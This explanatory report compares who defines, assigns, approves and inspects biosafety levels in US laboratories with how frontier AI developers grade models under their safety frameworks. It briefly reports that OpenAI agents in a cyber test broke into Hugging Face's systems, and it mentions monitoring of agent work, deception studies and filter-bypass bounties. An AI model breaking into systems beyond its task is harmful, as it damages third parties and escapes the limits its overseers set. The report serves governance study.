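# Who assigns and inspects safety levels: biosafety laboratories and AI developers compared

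## What the levels are and who acts on them

A biosafety level is a set of conditions for laboratory work with organisms or toxins that can harm people. It covers the building, safety equipment, working practices and staff training. The United States uses four levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each adds precautions to the one below. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published graded schemes that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced "AI Safety Levels" in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels.

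In both fields somebody has to decide which level applies, and a higher level costs money. It means more equipment and slower work for a laboratory, and it can mean a later or more restricted release for an AI company. The two fields differ less than they first appear to in who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

### The four biosafety levels

The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publish together. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) summarizes the descriptions for members of Congress.

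BSL-1 is for well-understood organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Staff usually work at an open bench and follow ordinary good practice, as students do when they grow a harmless strain of *E. coli*. BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard, such as dengue virus in culture. The laboratory restricts access during work, and staff use a safety cabinet or other containment equipment for anything that might splash or create an infectious mist.

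BSL-3 is for agents that may cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled. People who grow tuberculosis bacteria work at this level, in rooms with engineering controls such as directional airflow, which helps keep contaminated air out of the rest of the building. BSL-4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of airborne infection in the laboratory and cause frequently fatal disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is still unknown. Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola virus, is a BSL-4 agent.

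### Why a risk group is not a biosafety level

A risk group describes the agent, and a biosafety level describes the conditions under which people work with it. In the rules now in force, the *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, NIH (2024) sorts agents into four risk groups by the harm they do to healthy adults and by the treatments available:

- RG1 agents have no association with disease in healthy adults.
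- RG2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
- RG3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available.
- RG4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, and prevention or treatment is not usually available.

*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter in an older edition of the manual, states that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels". The numbers often match, so people confuse the two scales.

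The containment recommended for HIV depends on how much of the virus there is and what people do to it. NIH recommends BSL-2 for blood samples that may contain HIV. Staff who produce the virus in research quantities, or whose procedures may throw up droplets, stay in a BSL-2 room but add the practices and containment equipment of BSL-3. For industrial volumes, they need a full BSL-3 facility. Dengue virus, an RG2 agent, also moves above BSL-2 once researchers inoculate animals with it. A weakened strain that has irreversibly lost known means of causing disease may qualify for less containment than its parent.

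Anyone can look up a listed agent's risk group, but assigning a safety level requires judgement about the particular experiment. NIH writes that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process." In its *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft replacement for the current rules, NIH says that an unlisted agent does not automatically belong in RG1. It also asks the public whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers alter an agent's genes.

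### Capability thresholds and AI safety levels

The AI counterpart to these documents is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which model abilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such a framework and finds capability thresholds in nine of those frameworks. A capability threshold is a described ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher one is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

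"AI safety level" is a convenient name for any grade that a developer gives to a model or its safeguards, though companies' labels vary. Anthropic has used numbered ASLs, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

The biological distinction between risk groups and biosafety levels carries over reasonably well to AI. A capability threshold resembles a risk group because both describe what people are handling, and the safeguards that follow resemble a biosafety level. As with HIV, the safeguards depend on the activity as well as the hazard. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High threshold needs its full safeguards against misuse before release, while a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

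Biosafety laboratories and AI developers assign levels from different evidence. A virologist can usually start from a list of known agents, but no such list exists for new models, so the developer has to test what the model can do. If it makes little effort in testing, a capable model will look harmless. METR found an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

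The companies also define their levels differently, so two of them could agree on every test result for the same model and still report different levels. Suppose a model made it much easier for an unskilled person to develop and deliver a known biological weapon. Under the definitions that METR collected, Microsoft would class that ability as Critical. OpenAI would class it as High, because its Critical level requires the model either to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole production process without human intervention.

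### Five jobs

Safety levels involve several jobs, which different people can do. First, someone defines the levels, including what makes an agent RG3, what a BSL-3 laboratory must have, and what a model must be able to do to count as Critical. Someone then assigns a level to a particular experiment or model, and someone approves that choice or sends it back. Once work begins, someone inspects the safeguards to check that they exist and work. When people break the rules, someone has to enforce them. The distinction matters because one job can be done well while another fails. For example, a committee may approve the right level for a laboratory whose ventilation has stopped working.

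The table compares three settings. The ordinary university laboratory belongs to an institution that receives NIH money for research with altered genetic material. The select agent laboratory holds a pathogen or toxin from a federal list, which had 68 entries in August 2024. Holders must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run jointly. The frontier AI developer is a large company with a published framework.

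| Job | Ordinary US university laboratory | Select agent laboratory | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the definitions | NIH for risk groups; CDC and NIH for biosafety levels | The same bodies; federal departments also write the list of select agents | The developer |
| Assign a level | The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the research | The principal investigator and the institution | The developer |
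| Approve it | The institution's own biosafety committee; NIH too in certain cases | The institution; the federal programme reviews and certifies its biosafety plan | The developer |
| Inspect the safeguards | The institution's biosafety officer or other staff | The institution's staff and federal inspectors | The developer and any outside assessors it engages |
| Enforce the rules | The institution; NIH through its funding | The federal programme through registration; the health department's Inspector General through fines | The developer; California if a large developer breaks its own framework |

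Government officials do not normally assign the safety level in any of the three settings, so AI companies are not the only ones that set their own. In biological research, the institution where the work takes place determines the level in consultation with the principal investigator, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH itself sets the conditions for a few kinds of experiment, such as those that would make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it, but most research does not fall into these categories.

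CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory. Its foreword says it is "not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people use it as one. The foreword to the previous edition, CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), says that legislators and regulators have made compliance mandatory in some circumstances. Funding agencies do much the same when they include the manual in the terms of a grant.

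NIH funding also gives the NIH rules their force. If an institution breaks them, it can lose the grant for that project and its other NIH funds for research with altered genetic material, or NIH can require prior approval for every such project there. The rules also cover experiments at the institution that are funded by others. A university therefore has a lot to lose by breaking the rules, even though no federal inspector has to visit an ordinary laboratory.

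A biosafety committee must also currently get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for any project, a power that no outside body has over an AI developer's framework. In its table of proposed changes, NIH (2026) would require this approval only for first requests involving RG3 and RG4 agents, so committees could lower containment for RG2 agents on their own authority. The public can comment on the draft until 19 October 2026, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final policy for the fall. If NIH adopts the draft unchanged, American laboratories will have somewhat more freedom to set their own containment levels, at least at the lower end of the scale.

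Some laboratories have almost no outside check on their level. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy and agency guidance generally do not cover privately funded research, and that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties outside the select agent rules. Those rules covered 234 registered organisations in 2022. A private company with no federal grant and no select agents must still obey workplace safety law, for instance on bloodborne infections, but it can choose whether to follow the manual. This kind of laboratory, rather than a university one, is the closest biological counterpart to an AI developer.

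A California law and a European Union code of practice place real constraints on AI developers, but leave the content of the thresholds to each company. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must write and publish a framework, explain in it how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and comply with it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer could fully comply with the California law while using a threshold that most biologists would think far too high.

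The columns therefore differ most in who defines the levels, the job that comes before all the others. A researcher cannot redefine RG3, but an AI developer can change its own thresholds. METR found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR quoted in December 2025. Revision is legitimate in a field that moves this fast, since a fixed definition would soon be useless, but each company still sets the thresholds that apply to it.

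The biologists' definitions are not fully independent either, because the people who write them come from the field that has to follow them. More than 200 scientists and other specialists contributed to the current edition of the manual, according to CDC, and NIH runs laboratories of its own to which its draft policy would apply. Unlike an AI company, however, they write for every laboratory at once, and no particular experiment depends on what they decide.

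There are also sound reasons to let people close to the work assign the level. The principal investigator knows what the experiment involves, the committee knows the building and the staff, and an AI developer knows its model better than any visitor could. *Biological Risk Assessment* advises that harm is more likely when people underestimate a risk, but that needless safeguards add expense for little extra safety and may tempt staff to get round the rules. A laboratory or a company can therefore have a good case for a lower level. But it also saves money if its case is accepted, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether that influenced its judgement. Which of the five jobs can safely stay with the party that pays for the safeguards?

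## Assigning a biosafety level to laboratory work

An American university that takes NIH money largely decides the biosafety level of its own laboratory work, and it also pays for the safeguards. In August 2026 NIH proposed to decide more of the hardest cases itself and to let a single member of a university's biosafety committee approve many of the easy ones.

### The scientist's first assessment

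The principal investigator begins with the agent's risk group, which NIH lists in an appendix to its Guidelines for research with altered genetic material. NIH can revise this federal list, so a laboratory's starting point can change even when its work does not. In 2024 NIH reclassified West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus as Risk Group 2 agents. According to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary for scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, NIH did this to match the containment advice in the BMBL, the federal biosafety manual. NIH therefore changed the risk group to fit the containment advice, although in principle an agent's risk group helps to determine its containment.

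The investigator can then look the agent up in the BMBL, which recommends a minimum biosafety level for standard procedures with many known agents. These recommendations apply to agents as they occur in nature. Much research changes the agent or handles it in unusual ways, so NIH expects a separate risk assessment for each experiment even when the BMBL gives a level.

Genetic changes can raise or lower the biosafety level. If a strain is more hazardous than its parent, NIH advises the investigator to consider a higher level. Its advice is stronger for viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells. If an experiment is likely to make such a virus more harmful or able to infect new kinds of host, NIH says the investigator should seriously consider raising the level by at least one.

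Some organisms contain genetic material from several sources and have no obvious parent whose risk group can be looked up. NIH suggests that the investigator first consider the highest risk group among the sources, then ask what each piece of genetic material does. The investigator should start by assuming that every piece will work as it did in its original host. This assumption is cautious, but it considers each piece separately, and NIH also warns that a combination may be more dangerous than any of the source organisms.

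The appropriate biosafety level depends as much on how staff handle an agent as on the agent itself. Needles can inject the agent into a worker, some procedures release it into the air, and animals can bite. Large volumes make a spill worse. The investigator weighs these hazards together with the dose that causes infection, how well the agent survives outside a host, and whether a vaccine or treatment is available. Laboratories may add precautions without moving up a full level. For instance, staff who work with a respiratory virus in a BSL-2 room may need respirators, which BSL-2 does not normally require.

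The University of Minnesota's *Risk Assessment & Biosafety Containment Levels* tells its scientists to list each type of experiment on a form and propose a level for each, so a single project can have several levels. Putting new genes into harmless *E. coli* is usually BSL-1 work. Researchers often disable lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV, and use them as vectors. Work with these viruses generally belongs at BSL-2, with extra protective equipment where the virus might cause cancer. The university asks the investigator, as the expert on the material, to make the first assessment.

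### What the committee and the biosafety officer add

The form goes to the institutional biosafety committee. At Minnesota, administrative staff first check that it is complete and consistent. They also look for the building and room numbers, which the university uses to judge whether the rooms suit the proposed level. The committee then assesses for itself what containment the research needs, and considers the facilities, procedures and training of the laboratory staff.

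For most experiments that need advance approval, NIH requires the investigator to state where the genetic material comes from, what it is, which organisms will carry it, whether the laboratory will try to make a foreign protein from it, and what containment it will use. A committee can check these answers against the published literature and its members' own knowledge, and it can look at the building. But it has no laboratory of its own to test whether a modified virus is as weak as the investigator believes, so it depends heavily on the investigator's data for that.

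The biosafety officer's practical knowledge of the laboratories helps fill this gap. An institution must appoint an officer and give them a seat on the committee if it does research with altered genetic material at BSL-3 or BSL-4, works with cultures of more than ten litres, or studies gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. Universities that do only smaller and less hazardous work may not need one.

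The biosafety officer gives investigators technical advice, advises the committee that judges their proposals, and later inspects their laboratories. An officer who knows that a room has unreliable ventilation can raise the problem before anyone approves work there. But an officer who helped design the precautions may find it awkward to criticize them later, and the university whose laboratories the officer inspects also pays the officer's salary.

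### Who has to approve what

NIH sorts experiments with altered genetic material into six categories, which differ in who must approve the work and whether approval must come before it starts.

| Kind of experiment | Approval before work starts | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if this could make a disease harder to control and the microbe is not known to acquire the resistance naturally | The NIH Director and the committee | NIH |
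| Copying genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | NIH, with outside experts |
| Giving altered genetic material to human participants | The committee, and any other regulator with authority over the trial | The committee |
| Putting genetic material into RG2, RG3 or RG4 agents; many animal experiments; cultures of more than ten litres | The committee | NIH sets a usual level for most agents; the committee decides for many animal experiments and for large cultures |
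| Lower-risk work that fits no other category, such as growing cells that contain no more than two-thirds of a virus's genome | None; the investigator notifies the committee when work starts | NIH allows BSL-1 |
| Exempt work, such as handling genetic material that is outside any cell or virus and cannot enter one | None | Nobody, under these rules |

Experiments in the first category go through the most public review. NIH must publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow at least 15 days for comment before the Director decides. If an experiment fits one of the first three categories and also fits another, the stricter rules apply. Otherwise, an experiment that qualifies for an exemption is exempt even if it also fits another category, and the committee does not have to review it.

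The investigator makes the initial decision about which category an experiment belongs in. This matters most for work that can start as soon as the committee is notified. The committee still reviews such work, but if the investigator has misjudged the category, the experiment may be under way before anyone else notices. The risk is modest if the mistake concerns a harmless bacterium, but more serious if the investigator wrongly believes that a virus is too incomplete to reproduce.

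If the rules do not cover a case, a committee must wait for NIH to set the containment. For some research, no biosafety level is currently enough. Federal policy now prohibits two broad classes of high-risk work, including "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, all work identified as potentially belonging to that class remains on hold until NIH establishes its own requirements.

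Lowering a level is harder than raising one because a committee generally needs NIH's approval first, but the Guidelines make exceptions. When researchers put genetic material from an RG2 or RG3 agent into a harmless bacterium, the usual level is BSL-2, but the committee may lower it to BSL-1 without asking NIH.

The other exception concerns a much more dangerous virus. Influenza viruses with a minority of their genes from certain highly lethal H5N1 bird flu strains normally require BSL-3 with additional precautions. A committee may allow BSL-2 if it judges this safe in its own risk assessment and the virus is excluded from the select agent rules. NIH asks the committee to consider whether the new virus reproduces less and causes milder disease than its RG3 parent in at least two kinds of animal. For most other experiments, the main text of the Guidelines lists factors to weigh but no such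 specific test, so two competent committees could assign different levels based on the same information.

### How local the judgement is

NIH asks the institutional biosafety committee for an "independent assessment" of containment. The committee is independent in that its members did not design the experiment, but it is not independent of the university, which appoints all the members and may set their procedures.

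NIH limits this freedom in several ways. A committee needs at least five members who together have the right expertise. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. Each year the university sends NIH a list of the members with short biographies, and NIH's Office of Science Policy reviews and approves the membership. Members may not review a project they work on, expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in, though they may answer the committee's questions.

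These rules deal with the obvious conflicts of interest, but they do not remove the ordinary pressures of working in the same place. A virologist on the committee may review a colleague's proposal this month and submit one to the same colleagues next month. All the internal members work for an institution that benefits when a grant goes ahead. The two outsiders do not have that interest, but they can be outvoted on a committee of five, and they may know less virology than the applicant.

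Private companies that receive no NIH support can follow the Guidelines voluntarily, and NIH offers those that do a looser conflict rule. A company's internal committee members may vote on a project in which they have a direct financial interest, provided they do not work on it, but unaffiliated members with such an interest may not. NIH presumably loosened the rule for small biotechnology firms, where most of the qualified staff own shares and a stricter rule might leave hardly anyone to vote. The looser rule nonetheless applies to the organizations likely to have the strongest commercial interest in their projects.

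The Guidelines also leave out work with unmodified organisms, because they cover only altered genetic material. A university does not need approval under them to grow an unmodified RG3 bacterium, even if it receives millions of dollars from NIH. Its committee can review such work if the university asks it to, and the BMBL provides advice on containment. If the bacterium is a select agent, federal rules apply. Otherwise the university can decide how much review to require.

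NIH asks for more government involvement in some research it supports abroad. If the host country has its own rules on altered genetic material, the laboratory must follow them. If it has none, the project needs approval from an NIH-approved biosafety committee or an equivalent body, and a national authority must also accept it in writing. An American university doing the same experiment would usually need approval only from its own committee. The foreign requirement may owe more to diplomacy than to a belief that governments assess risk better.

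### What the public can see of a committee's work

Until recently, people outside an institution had to request the minutes of its committee. NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of meetings held since 1 June 2025 on a public website. The public can now see how often a committee meets, who attends and what it decides, but cannot tell from a vote to approve BSL-2 whether BSL-2 was the right level.

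The VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record a 24-minute meeting of this veterans' health system's biosafety committee on 11 February 2026. Nine voting members attended, two of them community representatives. The biosafety officer was absent, and an alternate voted instead. Only one community representative attended the January meeting.

At its February meeting, the committee decided how long its approvals should last. Some members thought annual resubmission was unnecessary, since applications rarely changed and investigators would submit amendments if they did. Others worried about losing track of high-risk studies. The committee chose three years for most projects and one year for those that require screening for "dual use", meaning that someone could also use the results to cause harm. This sensible compromise shows how much NIH leaves to local discretion.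 The minutes record nine votes in favour and ten abstentions, presumably a typing error, since there were only nine voters.

One committee's minutes cannot show how well committees perform in general, but they suggest questions that anyone could now ask of a larger sample, such as how often outside members attend and how often a committee raises the level an investigator has proposed. A committee that never changes a proposal might have excellent investigators, or it might not be reading carefully. Someone would have to assess the same proposals independently to find out which.

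Some critics think biosafety committees lack the resources they need. Representatives of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, argued in a meeting with NIH officials that the committees should have resources similar to those of other institutional bodies. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) also lists the group's more ambitious requests for a policy that applies to everyone and has the force of law.

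### What the 2026 draft would change

NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines on 19 August 2026. The draft would cover unmodified disease-causing agents, which the Guidelines do not, along with toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), and genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. It would apply to any institution that receives any NIH funding, whereas the present rules depend on NIH support for research with altered genetic material.

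NIH would also decide more of the difficult cases itself, setting the containment level for emerging, novel or zoonotic agents when the BMBL provides neither a risk group nor a recommended level. An emerging agent is one newly identified in nature. A novel agent is deliberately designed and does not exist in nature. A zoonotic agent is one that scientists reasonably suspect can pass from animals to people and cause disease. The institution's committee could not approve the work until NIH had decided. The committee could then require more containment than NIH had set, but not less.

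A good argument for this division of labour is that a local committee has the least information when an agent is new. If fifty universities receive samples of the same virus, it makes little sense for fifty committees to guess separately. But an outbreak is also when laboratories most need to start quickly. NIH promises to review requests to lower containment "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline, and the draft sets none for new agents either. If NIH were slow, the policy could delay research on a vaccine or a diagnostic test.

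NIH would also still decide the first request to lower containment for an RG3 or RG4 agent. The committee's chair or the biosafety officer would submit the request, with a description of the agent, the planned experiments, the committee's risk assessment and the data behind it. NIH would publish the levels it approved, and committees could then approve research with those agents at lower containment themselves. The published decisions would give committees shared precedents, which they largely lack now.

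For low-risk research, the draft would instead relax committee review. The full committee must now review every project that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve work with unmodified RG2 agents, modified RG1 agents, well-characterized cell lines and several other kinds of material. They would have to notify the committee and could refer difficult cases to it. But the draft would also remove the category of work that can start as soon as the investigator notifies the committee. Investigators would therefore need prior approval for work with modified RG1 agents and similar material, though a single colleague could give it.

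Several of the draft's safeguards already exist, at least in part. Committees must have two unaffiliated members, members must recuse themselves over direct financial interests, and institutions must post committee minutes. The draft would extend recusal to "any other conflict of interest", require a standard template for minutes, and keep the minutes online for at least five years. Institutions would also have to publish reports of laboratory incidents, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. They would post the list of committee members on their websites instead of sending it to NIH every year. They would also need NIH to approve a written assurance that they comply with the policy, with each approval lasting up to four years.

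The draft policy does not include the two larger changes Biosafety Now requested. Compliance would still be a condition of funding, though NIH asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund.

The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the current Guidelines will govern American laboratories well into 2027 even if NIH finishes this fall as planned.

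### One weakened virus under both sets of rules

Suppose a university laboratory has engineered a strain of an RG3 virus that lacks a gene the virus needs to cause severe disease. The investigator would like to work at BSL-2 because the university's BSL-3 rooms are expensive and heavily booked. According to the Minnesota guidance, scientists could request lower containment in a similar case, a lentivirus of RG3 origin that can no longer reproduce.

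Under the current Guidelines, the investigator starts from the RG3 parent. Adding genetic material to an RG3 agent usually requires BSL-3, so the investigator must justify an exception. The justification rests on NIH's allowance for strains that have irreversibly lost known means of causing disease, and most of the argument is likely to be over whether the loss is irreversible. The case is stronger for a strain that lacks a whole gene than for one with a small mutation that might reverse itself. The committee will also want to know whether the virus could recover the missing gene from another source.

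Even if the committee agrees, it cannot let the work begin at BSL-2. The exceptions for harmless bacteria and bird flu do not apply, so the request goes to NIH's Office of Science Policy. NIH treats this as a "minor action", so it does not have to give public notice, as it does for drug-resistance experiments. NIH makes the decision, but much of its evidence comes from the laboratory that wants the lower level. If the virus were a select agent, the university would also have to satisfy the federal select agent programme.

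The draft would lead to much the same result for this laboratory. The committee would assess the strain and petition NIH, NIH would decide, and the committee could still insist on BSL-3 if it doubted that the staff or the building were ready. The main difference is that NIH would then publish its decision, and the next university that wanted to use the same strain at BSL-2 would need only its own committee's approval.

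The two sets of rules differ more when scientists weaken a virus without engineering it, by growing it repeatedly in the laboratory until it accumulates mutations. The current Guidelines do not cover such a strain unless researchers also add altered genetic material to it. The university could therefore choose BSL-2 on its own authority, with the BMBL as advice, as long as the virus was not a select agent. The draft counts stable changes from repeated growth as genetic modification, so the first request would go to NIH. This is an improvement, because a worker who inhales the virus faces the same danger whichever method produced it.

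The draft allows a committee to approve research with RG3 agents "that NIH has previously approved to be conducted at lower containment", but NIH has not defined how closely the new experiment must resemble the old one. For example, NIH might have approved BSL-2 for growing the weakened strain in cells, and a second university might then want to infect mice with it. Animal work brings new hazards, such as bites and contaminated bedding. The second university's committee can decide alone if NIH's approval covers the strain, but the request has to go back to NIH if the approval covers only the original experiment.

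## Assigning a safety level to an AI model

A university that wants to study a weakened virus at BSL-2 may have to persuade its own committee and then NIH. An AI developer can assign a safety level to its own model without outside approval, and outsiders learn about most of the process from what the developer publishes.

### From threshold to system card

A developer first decides which abilities to grade. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not cause in the same way with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible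 to remedy. Persuasion did not fit these criteria, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025, and a model's improvement at persuasion no longer counts toward any level.

Each of the three abilities has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds, and the one for models that automate research shows how hard such definitions are to write. Anthropic will consider it met if, among other things, AI progress runs at double its normal rate. Progress compounds, so if a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has revised this threshold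 twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

The developer then decides which models need a full assessment. OpenAI assesses any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and significant changes to an old one, such as letting customers retrain it. A smaller model derived from one that fell below High usually needs no further assessment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases. An error at this stage means that work needing close review does not get it, as happens when an investigator chooses the wrong NIH category.

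OpenAI's tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, which may be much more than an ordinary customer sees. Testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better techniques may later draw out more.

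The automated tests have preset pass marks that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. The group also considers how good the tests were, so it does not decide on scores alone.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause harm, either through a malicious user or by acting on its own. For each one, they specify a safeguard, a way to measure it and the result it must achieve. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer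 and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A university, by contrast, cannot justify moving from BSL-3 to BSL-2 on the grounds that another university has done so.

After the decision, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's newest flagship model, has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. A card can change after the release. OpenAI (2026) logged additions to this one on 22 and 29 September, including results on updated versions of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

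### What happened to Anthropic's ASL numbers

Anthropic no longer assigns ASL numbers to its models, though it still uses them for safeguards. In the first version of its policy, an ASL could describe either a model or the protections around it. From October 2024 the term meant only the protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures.

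Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, kept the numbers only for protections that already exist. Anthropic still promises to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" against people with basic training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These include automated filters on what the model reads and writes, and rewards for people who report ways to bypass them. Version 3 does not list controls for a future ASL-4, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For the most advanced help with weapons, for example, the developer should argue convincingly that neither access to its model nor theft of it would make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely.

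The same rewrite dropped the unconditional pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and the arguments for future levels are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans appear in a separate roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the roadmap's goals as explicitly not hard commitments.

Anthropic's approach relies on a convincing risk assessment instead of a list of required safeguards, which would be unusual for a biology laboratory. An inspector with a list of BSL-3 features can check whether a room is missing one. If the laboratory only had to argue convincingly that nothing would escape, the inspector would need to be good enough to judge the argument. But people have built many BSL-3 rooms and know what works in them, whereas nobody has yet secured an AI model against the strongest attackers, so a premature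 list could require the wrong things. Anthropic accepts that its approach has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Who decides and who sees the evidence

In both companies the final decision belongs to executives.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually from some outsiders | Staff test the model; the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation |
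| Makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership |
| Oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| How staff can object | Comment on the draft; report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Raise concerns under a company policy; request a summary of the results and the recommendation |
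| Outsiders who may see unpublished evidence | Reviewers, in certain cases | Testers and experts, when OpenAI decides to involve them |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board. Normally the board and the trust receive the assessment after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. An extra check is sensible here because a company can nearly always find a competitor whose models seem riskier.

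Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has cut so much from the public report that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive an almost uncut report and have 30 days to publish their opinion of it, but they can finish after the executives have decided. Anthropic also pays for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedure, which does not cover whether its decisions were good.

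OpenAI has more discretion over whom to involve. It uses outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. The company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations, so outsiders cannot tell how many it reviews.

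Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required an internal governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company could make a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level generally available. The company said it would aim to inform the authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

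### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and tests from the previous few days. It released Astra less than a month later. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

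Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and many training and testing jobs were still on hold.

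A security incident caused some of the delay. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its research systems. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay the provisional classification caused.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In work led by experts, it also found ways to compromise a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.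 Whether that amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

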